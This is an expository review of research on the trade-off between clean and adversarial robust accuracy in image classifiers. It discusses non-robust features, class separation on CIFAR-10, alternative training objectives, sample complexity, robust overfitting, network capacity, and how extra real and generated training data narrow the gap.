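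Only the pictures differ between the last two rows, so fragility depends on what the pictures contain. But at a budget of 0.5, the rebuilt pictures recover less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives. The experiment also provides little evidence about the loss of clean accuracy, because rebuilding the pictures from a fragile network already loses 7.6 points, and using a robust one loses only 2.3 more.

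The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the paper, some of which narrowed its claims. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that some adversarial examples have causes other than non-robust features. They still maintain that non-robust features exist and that networks will stay fragile unless training discourages their use.

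Gabriel Goh found that robust features leak into the set with random labels. The alterations nudge these features slightly towards the new label, and a network can get a small amount of test accuracy from this alone. The leak can't explain the results from the set with shifted labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is too broad, because it includes mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definition does not quite match the intuition, but they answer that networks trained on the mislabelled pictures would have learned nothing of value if all non-robust features were such mixtures.

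Non-robust features don't by themselves make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. The experiments show that a network can classify many photographs with non-robust features alone, but not that it needs them. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions with non-robust features for which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on these distributions finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one. Whether the loss can be avoided depends on whether the non-robust features contain information about the label that the robust ones lack. Tsipras and colleagues designed their task so that they do, but nobody knows whether this is true of photographs.

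### When overlapping classes cause a loss

Classes can overlap without causing a trade-off, as another model from Ilyas and colleagues shows. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because it divides by the variance, it gives a large weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. This is sensible on clean inputs, but a small push in such a direction has a large effect on the answer.

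Training against an ℓ2 attacker keeps the true means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose 1/λ is 1 and two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01. The formula raises them to about 2.62 and 1.11. With equal distances between the class means, ordinary training gives the low-variance direction 100 times the weight of the other, and robust training gives it only about 2.4 times the weight. The robust classifier therefore makes less use of the most reliable direction and loses accuracy.

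If the variance is the same in every direction, the formula scales all the weights equally and the classifier's predictions don't change. Robust training then doesn't reduce accuracy, however much the classes overlap. The loss of accuracy comes from a mismatch between the shape of the data and the shape of the set of perturbations the attacker is allowed.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) has a related theorem about simplified transformers that classify inputs from overlapping normal distributions. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount that depends on the perturbation budget and the distributions, except when the budget is zero or in one special case of the data.

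### How far apart are the classes?

If photographs behaved like the artificial task, an attacker could turn a typical picture of one class into a typical picture of another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every picture in four collections to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the attacker's budgets and the smallest distances in colour levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits.

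| Collection | Budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The distance between pictures of different classes has to be more than 2ε, so that the permitted changes to one never overlap with those to the other. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes are 54 colour levels apart, and twice the budget is 16 levels. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with 24 levels against 16. Restricted ImageNet has a distance of 46 levels and a budget of about 1.3, but the distance would also be enough for the more usual budget of 4/255. Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. No classifier could get both copies of a duplicate right if their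 labels conflict, even without an attack.

Given this separation, an accurate robust classifier is easy to describe. It measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. In CIFAR-10, an unaltered cat is 0 levels from the cats and at least 54 from any other class. After an attack of eight levels, it is at most 8 from the cats and at least 46 from any other class, so the classifier still answers "cat". Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, this classifier is right on every input under any attack with a budget up to r.

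The rule requires a list of every possible cat picture, so nobody can use it. Its purpose is to prove that a suitable classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that this doesn't mean a program could learn one from the available data.

Yang and colleagues use their result to argue against Tsipras's example, and conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. The classes in the example are not separated, because a normal distribution has no outer limit, so inputs of either class can turn up anywhere, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Tsipras's theorem also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the two class means in each weak feature, whereas the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the distances in the table.

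That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Yang and colleagues say that distances between the pictures in a collection don't prove anything about all the pictures that could occur. Tsipras's task shows how much a sample can differ from the full range of possible inputs. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from it, as many as CIFAR-10 has training pictures, again with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one feature, and among 10,000 noisy features at least one difference will be large. It is practically certain that every pair from opposite classes will be more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the budget. Relative to the budget, the sample is much better separated than CIFAR-10, and the nearest-class rule would be right on all of it under attack. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier can be both highly accurate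 and robust on new inputs from this task.

The same caution applies to another result that Yang and colleagues cite. Other researchers used optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions, to calculate a lower limit on the errors that any classifier must make under attack on the standard image datasets. The limit was zero for attacks that changed the images by typical amounts. The researchers therefore found no obstacle in those datasets, but there could still be one in photographs generally.

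Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. The labels record what people see, and people mostly see the same thing after a change of eight levels, although some attacked pictures do look like a different class to them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* treats this as proof that classifiers with high robust accuracy are possible. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people don't notice. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be robust at a human level of accuracy, but not that it could also have the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best fragile networks on CIFAR-10.

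Researchers have proved that a trade-off exists for some distributions, but nobody has proved whether one exists for natural photographs at the usual budgets. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) are right to limit the claim in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, where they cite Tsipras's result as showing a conflict "under certain data distributions".

The accuracies of existing models don't show whether the loss is built into the data. The large vision transformer from Wu's group has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Tsipras's task with p = 0.95, a model with that clean accuracy could have a robust accuracy of up to 80.6%. The transformer is below that limit, so its results would be possible whether or not photographs contain a trade-off of that size.

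### Changing the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, look for the cause of the lost accuracy in what adversarial training minimises. They accept requiring the same label for every permitted version of a picture, but object that the usual robust error also requires the same probabilities.

Write p(y|x) for the true probability of each label given picture x, and q(y|x) for the network's estimate. Adversarial training looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

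KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the estimate q matches p and is zero when they are equal. The formula compares the network's estimate for the altered picture with the true probabilities for the original one. Suppose the original is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, and for an altered version the true figures are 70% and 30%. A network that gives exactly the right probabilities for both pictures gets a penalty of about 0.12, although "cat" is the best answer each time. It could reduce the penalty by giving a worse estimate for the altered picture. Training therefore pushes the network to smooth out real differences between neighbouring pictures.

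Pang and colleagues propose the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which changes one term:

KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) )

SCORE instead compares the network's output with the true probabilities for the altered picture. A network that gives the right probabilities everywhere has zero error on both clean and attacked pictures, so the two aims have the same solution. Pang and colleagues tested this on a task with a single input value, two classes and 60,000 training examples. A small network trained with the usual robust error learned the wrong probabilities. When trained with SCORE, it came close to the right ones, and Pang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the network's limited size.

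Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimise SCORE indirectly. They showed that if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE and the usual robust error differ by at most a constant C. C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over pictures. Lowering the usual error therefore lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but pushing it well below C makes SCORE rise again. In the one-input task C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to roughly that value. Pang and colleagues suggest this is one reason long adversarial training can make a network worse on new pictures.

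In practice, they change the training loss to use the squared difference between probabilities. With the TRADES loss on a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. With Mądry's form of adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 82.46% to 82.13% and robust accuracy rose from 48.39% to 49.41%.

The gains were larger for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated pictures, whose clean accuracy rose from 85.97% in earlier work to 88.61%. However, much of that gain may have come from lowering β, the weight TRADES puts on its penalty for differences between the outputs for the original and altered pictures. With the squared loss throughout, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The network's clean accuracy is still about six points below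 that of the fragile WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench.

SCORE resolves the conflict between two training objectives, which is a narrower problem than the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label is the same for every permitted version of a picture. If so, a network with the right probabilities has the best possible clean and robust accuracy. But the assumption excludes tasks like Tsipras's, where a shift of 2η usually makes the other label far more likely. Yang and colleagues tried to find out whether it holds for nearly all photographs. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited.

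### Work from 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound how far robustness moves the boundary between two classes. The most accurate boundary runs through the points where both classes are equally likely. They proved that the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of this boundary if the accurate boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The best robust boundary therefore converges to the accurate one as the budget ε shrinks to zero. The theorem allows classifiers of any shape, but it assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

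Tsipras's trade-off theorem covers all classifiers, though Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones when they contrast it with their own. The two theorems are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues assume that the inputs vary continuously, while Tsipras's strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1.

The new theorem gives little information about photographs at the usual budgets. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that number times the budget is about 96, on a scale where no two pictures are more than 1 apart. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem doesn't limit where the robust boundary can be. The version for finite data needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and would have more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10.

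An experiment in *Robust Alignment* by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) is more informative about actual networks. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training pictures closest to the decision boundary, which the network classified correctly but would misclassify after an attack of only 0.8/255. When they weakened the training attacks on these pictures alone, the network's robustness hardly changed, and with a suitable reduction its clean accuracy rose. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures made the network much less robust. So adversarial training normally loses at least some accuracy without any measurable gain in robustness, and that part of the loss can't be necessary for robustness. Like Pang and colleagues, they conclude that training should keep the label fixed under attack while letting the network's internal response to the picture change.

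## Why does training lose accuracy if an accurate robust model exists?

Even if a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, training has to find it with a limited number of pictures and weights, by taking small steps that lower a loss. Researchers have found problems with each of these. Most of the problems explain why robust accuracy stays low, and only a few explain why a robust model makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

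### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which accuracy is easier to achieve than robustness. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each input has d features. The features are normally distributed with means yθ and the same standard deviation σ. The vector θ has a length of about √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times the fourth root of d.

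The simplest way to learn this task is to take one labelled example (x, y), use yx as the weights of a linear classifier, and stop. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier is very likely to have a clean accuracy of at least 99%. To reach 99% under attack, they average yx over n examples. Except at very small budgets, where one example is still enough, their proof asks for

n ≥ c · ε² · √d

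where c is a constant and the budget ε is at most 1/4. They also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples (again up to a constant), the expected robust accuracy of any method is at most about 50%, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1, and σ is 5. After one example, each weight is the true mean plus an error of typical size 5. On a clean input, the true parts of the weights add up to a score of about 10,000. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.25 moves each one against its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the total size of the weights. The average weight is about 4.1 in size, most of it error,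 so the score drops by about 10,200 and the classifier does no better than guessing.

Averaging more examples shrinks the errors, which reduces the attacker's effect. Three examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy here. With a million features and the noise scaled up to match, one example still gives the same clean accuracy, but 15 are needed for the same robust accuracy. With 100 million features, about 120 are needed.

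The limit applies to every learning method because the attacker can use the training examples too. Those examples allow only an estimate of the class means. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other, so the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. With few examples and a lot of noise, the best estimate is close to zero in every feature, so the whole shift fits within the budget.

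Unlike the task from Tsipras's group, this one has no lasting conflict between accuracy and robustness, since the averaged classifier achieves both with enough examples. But the theorem doesn't explain why training loses clean accuracy. More examples improve clean and robust accuracy, and nothing in the proof makes a robust classifier worse on clean inputs.

The number of extra examples robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second task from Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each feature by less than 1, and can then learn from a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer to a network greatly reduced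 the number of training images it needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no noticeable difference.

In experiments on photographs, networks were trained on subsets of different sizes from SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained wide network fitted its training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on the test pictures was only 47%. The network was therefore large enough to be robust on its training pictures, but had difficulty generalizing that robustness to new ones. At least in the first task, the missing examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example is enough there, given enough unlabelled ones.

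### When correct examples increase the error

A shortage of data can also reduce clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a problem small enough to solve by hand. The task is to predict y from three inputs. The true rule is y = 4x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃, with weights (4, 0, 2) and no noise. (I chose these numbers for easy arithmetic.) The learner has fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit. It picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, a simplified version of how very large models choose among solutions that fit the data.

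The first training example is x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 2. It fixes the third weight at 2, and the learner sets the other two to zero. A second, equally correct example is then added, x = (1, 1, 0) with y = 4. The first two weights must now add up to 4, and the smallest weights that do so are 2 and 2.

| Training data | Learned weights | Error in first weight | Error in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
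| One example | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Two examples | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The second example halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second, which was right before. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much each input varies in the data. The average squared error on new inputs is λ₁ times the squared error in the first weight plus λ₂ times that in the second, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the first two inputs. If both are 1, the extra example lowers the error from 16 to 8. If λ₂ is 10, it raises the error from 16 to 44. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the extra example does harm when

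λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

which here means whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. A third example that separates the first two weights would reveal the true rule and bring the error to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues proved the same in general for problems of this kind: extra examples do no harm if all the examples together determine every weight, or if the inputs vary equally in every direction.

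Adversarial training adds slightly altered copies of existing points, whereas the second example above is a new point. Raghunathan and colleagues give a closer illustration, in which the true function is a staircase and a few training points lie on its steps. The smoothest curve through these points is nearly a straight line, which is a good approximation everywhere. Adding copies of the points, shifted slightly to either side and with the same correct values, forces the curve to flatten out around each one. The smoothest curve that does this has the right shape near the training points but swings far from the staircase where they are rare, so it fits worse overall.

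This is the most direct explanation of why a robust model could make more mistakes on clean pictures even though an accurate robust one exists. It doesn't require overlapping classes, wrong labels or a network that is too small. But the theory covers only linear models with no noise, so the evidence that it applies to image networks has to come from experiments. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled pictures. They infer that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, but that extrapolates well beyond the amount of data in CIFAR-10.

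Their result is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Tsipras's group, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few pictures and reduced it when there were more. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) that allows for both results. In that analysis, the accuracy loss under a small budget first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, while under a large enough budget it never disappears. Nobody has shown that one set of image experiments falls in the growing phase and the other in the shrinking phase, and differences in networks or budgets could equally explain the disagreement. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled data, avoids the loss in the linear case.

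### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network's accuracy on new pictures usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, when training continues after it has fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test pictures peaks and then declines, while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training program first reduced the size of its weight updates.

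| Collection and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These accuracies were measured under PGD and would probably be lower under AutoAttack. The final ImageNet figure is an average over the last five passes, and it varied by about nine points. The same thing happened with ℓ2 budgets, single-step attacks, and the TRADES loss. Reducing the update size more gradually only made the curve smoother and its peak lower.

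The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures held back from training are enough to identify that point. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best version from any point in training. Stopping early also made Mądry's original method about as robust as TRADES, which researchers had considered a substantial advance. Some published differences between training methods may therefore reflect when training stopped.

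Robust overfitting is consistent with the view that robust training lacks data. The network can learn the attacked versions of its training pictures in ever finer detail without learning much that applies to other pictures. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, the severe decline disappeared, although robust accuracy fluctuated a lot from one pass to the next. They don't claim to have a full explanation. One possible cause is the mismatch that Pang's group found in the usual robust error, where pushing the error too low moves the network away from the true probabilities. Robust overfitting shows that adversarial training uses limited data poorly. But the table concerns robust accuracy, so the overfitting doesn't by itself explain errors on unaltered pictures.

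### Can the network be too small?

A robust classifier must give steady answers around every picture, and this may take more weights than classifying the pictures alone. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a bound of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider n training points in d dimensions whose labels are partly random, and a model with p weights that fits the points so closely that it also fits some of the randomness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the model's output changes with its input. Under fairly general conditions, this constant is at least about

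√(nd / p)

A model can fit n points with roughly n weights, but it needs on the order of nd weights, where d is the input dimension, to keep its Lipschitz constant near 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights. If we ignore the constants in the theorem, its output must be at least twice as steep somewhere as that of a network with 154 million weights.

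The bound is a necessary condition, so a network with nd weights may still be fragile, and training may not find a smooth solution even if one exists. The bound also applies only to models that fit noise in the labels, and other models can be smooth with far fewer weights. A network may also be steep in some places and still classify most pictures robustly. Finally, the theorem concerns the fit to the training points, so it does not show how much clean accuracy a small network must lose to be robust.

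It isn't clear what d should be for photographs either. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the pictures of one class may vary in only about 20 ways. With d = 20, nd for CIFAR-10 is a million, and every network in common use has more parameters than that.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a harsher, worst-case result for two well-separated classes, like those that Yang's group measured in image collections. A network of moderate size can be robust on all its training examples, but for some such distributions, no network can be robust on new examples unless its size grows exponentially with d. This holds even when a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, so that high clean accuracy is easy to achieve. If the inputs lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the necessary size is exponential in k instead.

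The argument from separation uses the nearest-class rule to show that an accurate robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, but a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the accuracy loss in practice, since deep networks can fit even random labels. But fitting the training set is the easy part in Li's result, so the ability to do so doesn't rule out limited capacity as the cause. It is still unknown whether photographs resemble the bad distributions that Li and colleagues constructed for their proof.

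Experiments show that larger models can reach higher robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of different widths and found that the best robust accuracy reached during training kept rising with width, up to the widest models, even though all of them later overfitted. Based on the theory, the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude that robust training requires both a lot of data and many parameters.

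### Conflicting gradients

Suppose the data and the network are both sufficient. Training could still fail because it improves the weights in small steps, and a step that helps on attacked pictures may hurt on clean ones. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, measured how strongly the two aims pull the weights in different directions. For each batch of pictures they compute a clean gradient g_c, from the loss on the unaltered pictures, and an adversarial gradient g_a, from the loss on the attacked ones. Their measure of conflict is

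μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

For two gradients of length 1, μ is 0 when they point the same way (cosine 1), 1 when they are at right angles (cosine 0) and 2 when they point in opposite directions (cosine −1).

Many training methods minimise a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses, so each update follows the same weighted average of their gradients. If the two gradients are equal and opposite, an evenly weighted average is zero and the network's weights stop changing. Xue and colleagues argue that such conflicts leave networks stuck at poor solutions, with lower clean and adversarial accuracy than they could reach.

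They first tested this on a linear classifier that tells 1s from 2s in MNIST, for which the worst attack has an exact formula. As they raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew roughly with the square of the budget, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They also found conflict when training ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several kinds of attack. A theorem limits μ to a constant times ε² for ℓ2 budgets and a constant times d²ε² for ℓ∞ budgets. These are upper limits, so they don't show that conflict must grow with the budget. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, d²ε² is about 9,300.

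Gradient conflict describes the loss of accuracy better than it explains it. In the MNIST experiment the budget changed along with the conflict, and a larger budget makes the task harder whatever the gradients do. The conflict measure, μ, can also grow because the gradients get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same. More importantly, the gradients would oppose each other even at the best possible compromise. When training has minimised a weighted average of two losses, the weighted gradients cancel, because otherwise a further step would lower the average. Cancellation therefore doesn't show whether a network is stuck at a poor solution or has reached a real limit.

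A direct test would be to remove the conflict and see whether both accuracies rise. Xue and colleagues report that both rise with their modified update, but their main CIFAR-10 results don't include AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained this way has 74.4% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD and 63.0% under a version that adapts its step size. A difference this large suggests that ordinary PGD is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

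### Pictures near the decision boundary

Other researchers look for the cause of the loss in particular pictures. A common view is that adversarial training produces an overcomplicated boundary between classes because the network has not learned the hardest attacked pictures well enough. This view has led to contradictory advice. Some methods give more weight to pictures near the boundary, while others use weaker attacks on them.

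In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and measured how far each picture's class scores moved. The scores moved less on pictures where the attack succeeded than on those the network still got right, the opposite of what one would expect. Wang and Liu conclude that training had made the network too insensitive to changes in the hard pictures. They think it treats these changes as noise and ignores information that could help it place its decision boundary better.

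This measurement has a simpler possible explanation. A picture close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it, while one far away can have a large change and stay on the correct side. Successful attacks would therefore tend to involve small changes even if training had treated every picture equally well. Wang and Liu did find the opposite pattern in an ordinarily trained network, where the scores changed more on the pictures it got wrong. But they tested that network with random noise rather than PGD, so the comparison changes the attack as well as the training.

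The *Robust Alignment* experiment provides stronger evidence. Suitably weakening the attacks on pictures near the boundary raised clean accuracy, which supports the claim that full-strength attacks on these pictures reduce it. Wang and colleagues think the full-strength attacks have no regular pattern that a network could apply to new pictures. Training on them would then make the network protect small regions around individual pictures, which complicates the boundary for no benefit. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The networks were also small and trained on the original pictures.

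### The dimension of a class

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric cause. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9, including any that a person wouldn't recognize as anything. To sample the manifold for "cat", for example, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill.

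Their main estimate is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions of the samples:

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If one direction has variance 10 and the other two have variance 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets when samples are limited.

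| CIFAR-10, average class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | about 10 | about 20 |
| Fragile WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | at least 150 |

The set of images that the fragile network classifies as "cat" has almost as many dimensions as the whole input space, which has 3,072, so there is a "cat" image close to nearly any input. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why small alterations can change the network's classification. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and larger changes were needed to turn noise into an image they confidently assigned to a class. The trends on ImageNet were similar. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the fewest dimensions produced samples that people can recognise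 as horses, dogs and deer, whereas samples from the fragile network look like noise.

The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. Nobody trained these networks to have lower dimensions, and adversarial training could have changed both dimension and robustness. The method may also create some of the correlation. Fragile networks often assign ordinary photographs a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones assign only 60% to 70% to the photographs they classify correctly. A 90% cutoff therefore selects a broad set of inputs for a fragile network, but only inputs with unusually high confidence for a robust one. Every sample also begins as noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and keeps most of that variation if a small change is enough to reach the cutoff. High dimension and short distance may therefore partly reflect how little the noise had to change.

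Salvatore and colleagues base their causal argument on a simplified model in which the class is a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term for points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With D = 3,072, this squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves a picture by a squared distance of only 3. Even a class that fills every dimension is therefore typically about four times farther away than the attacker can reach, so in this model dimension alone doesn't make the attack succeed.

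The study compares dimension with robust accuracy but not with clean accuracy, so it is evidence about why networks are fragile, not about why robust ones make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Training a network to lower the dimension of its classes, with the same design and pictures, would test both questions. If the hypothesis is right, robust accuracy should rise, and measuring clean accuracy would show whether gaining robustness this way also lowers it.

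## How far do more data and compute close the gap?

If robust models lose clean accuracy partly because they have too few training images, then more images should raise both their clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 both have risen. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers increased the number of training images from 50,000 to 500 million, and the clean accuracy of the leading robust networks rose from about 85% to about 94%. Networks also grew and training recipes improved over the same years, so not all of the gain came from more data.

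### Half a million unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection of small web pictures. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took more pictures from that collection. Their method, robust self-training, first trains a fragile network on the 50,000 labelled pictures. That network then labels the new pictures, and a second network trains adversarially on both sets.

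A fragile network can label pictures well because it is right about 96% of the time on ordinary pictures, and nobody is attacking it during labelling. Finding relevant pictures was harder, since most of the Tiny Images dataset shows nothing from the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else, used its scores to pick 50,000 pictures for each of the ten classes, and left out any that closely resembled a test picture.

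| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (published TRADES network), no extra pictures | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, 500,000 extra pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary, the same 500,000 extra pictures | 96.4% | 0% |

These robust accuracies predate AutoAttack and would probably be lower under it, but the clean accuracies would not change. The last two rows compare a robust and a fragile network trained on the same pictures, which most comparisons don't do. Their clean accuracies differ by 6.7 points. Without the extra pictures the gap was about 11 points, because the fragile network gained only 0.4 points from them and the robust one gained 4.8. Some of the 4.8 may come from other differences between the TRADES network and the robust network trained with the extra pictures. Still, the extra pictures helped the robust network far more,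 as one would expect if adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training.

Extra pictures help almost as much without labels as with them. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled pictures of house numbers, by training with and without those labels. For perturbations of up to 4/255, a network trained on the core 73,000 pictures had 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra pictures without their labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, and including the labels added another 0.4 points to each. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 8,000 labelled pictures plus the unlabelled ones had higher robust accuracy than one trained only on all 50,000 labelled pictures.

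Additional pictures helped less as the collection grew. The first 100,000 unlabelled pictures gave roughly half the benefit of the full 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems blur the trend. Altering existing pictures did not work as well as adding new ones. Two popular methods, which crop, mask and recolour training pictures, clearly improved ordinary training but barely helped adversarial training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) presents a very similar method, developed independently and also using Tiny Images, and Carmon and colleagues describe its results as comparable to theirs.

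### Generated pictures

An image generator can supply far more CIFAR-like pictures than anyone could collect. Gowal and colleagues were among the first to train on them, in *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021). With a million generated pictures, the WideResNet-28-10 from Pang's group had a clean accuracy of 88.61%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used up to 50 million, and by 2023 its WideResNet-70-16 held the record for robust accuracy, at 70.69% under AutoAttack. The four CIFAR-10 networks from 2023 on RobustBench average 93.16% clean accuracy.

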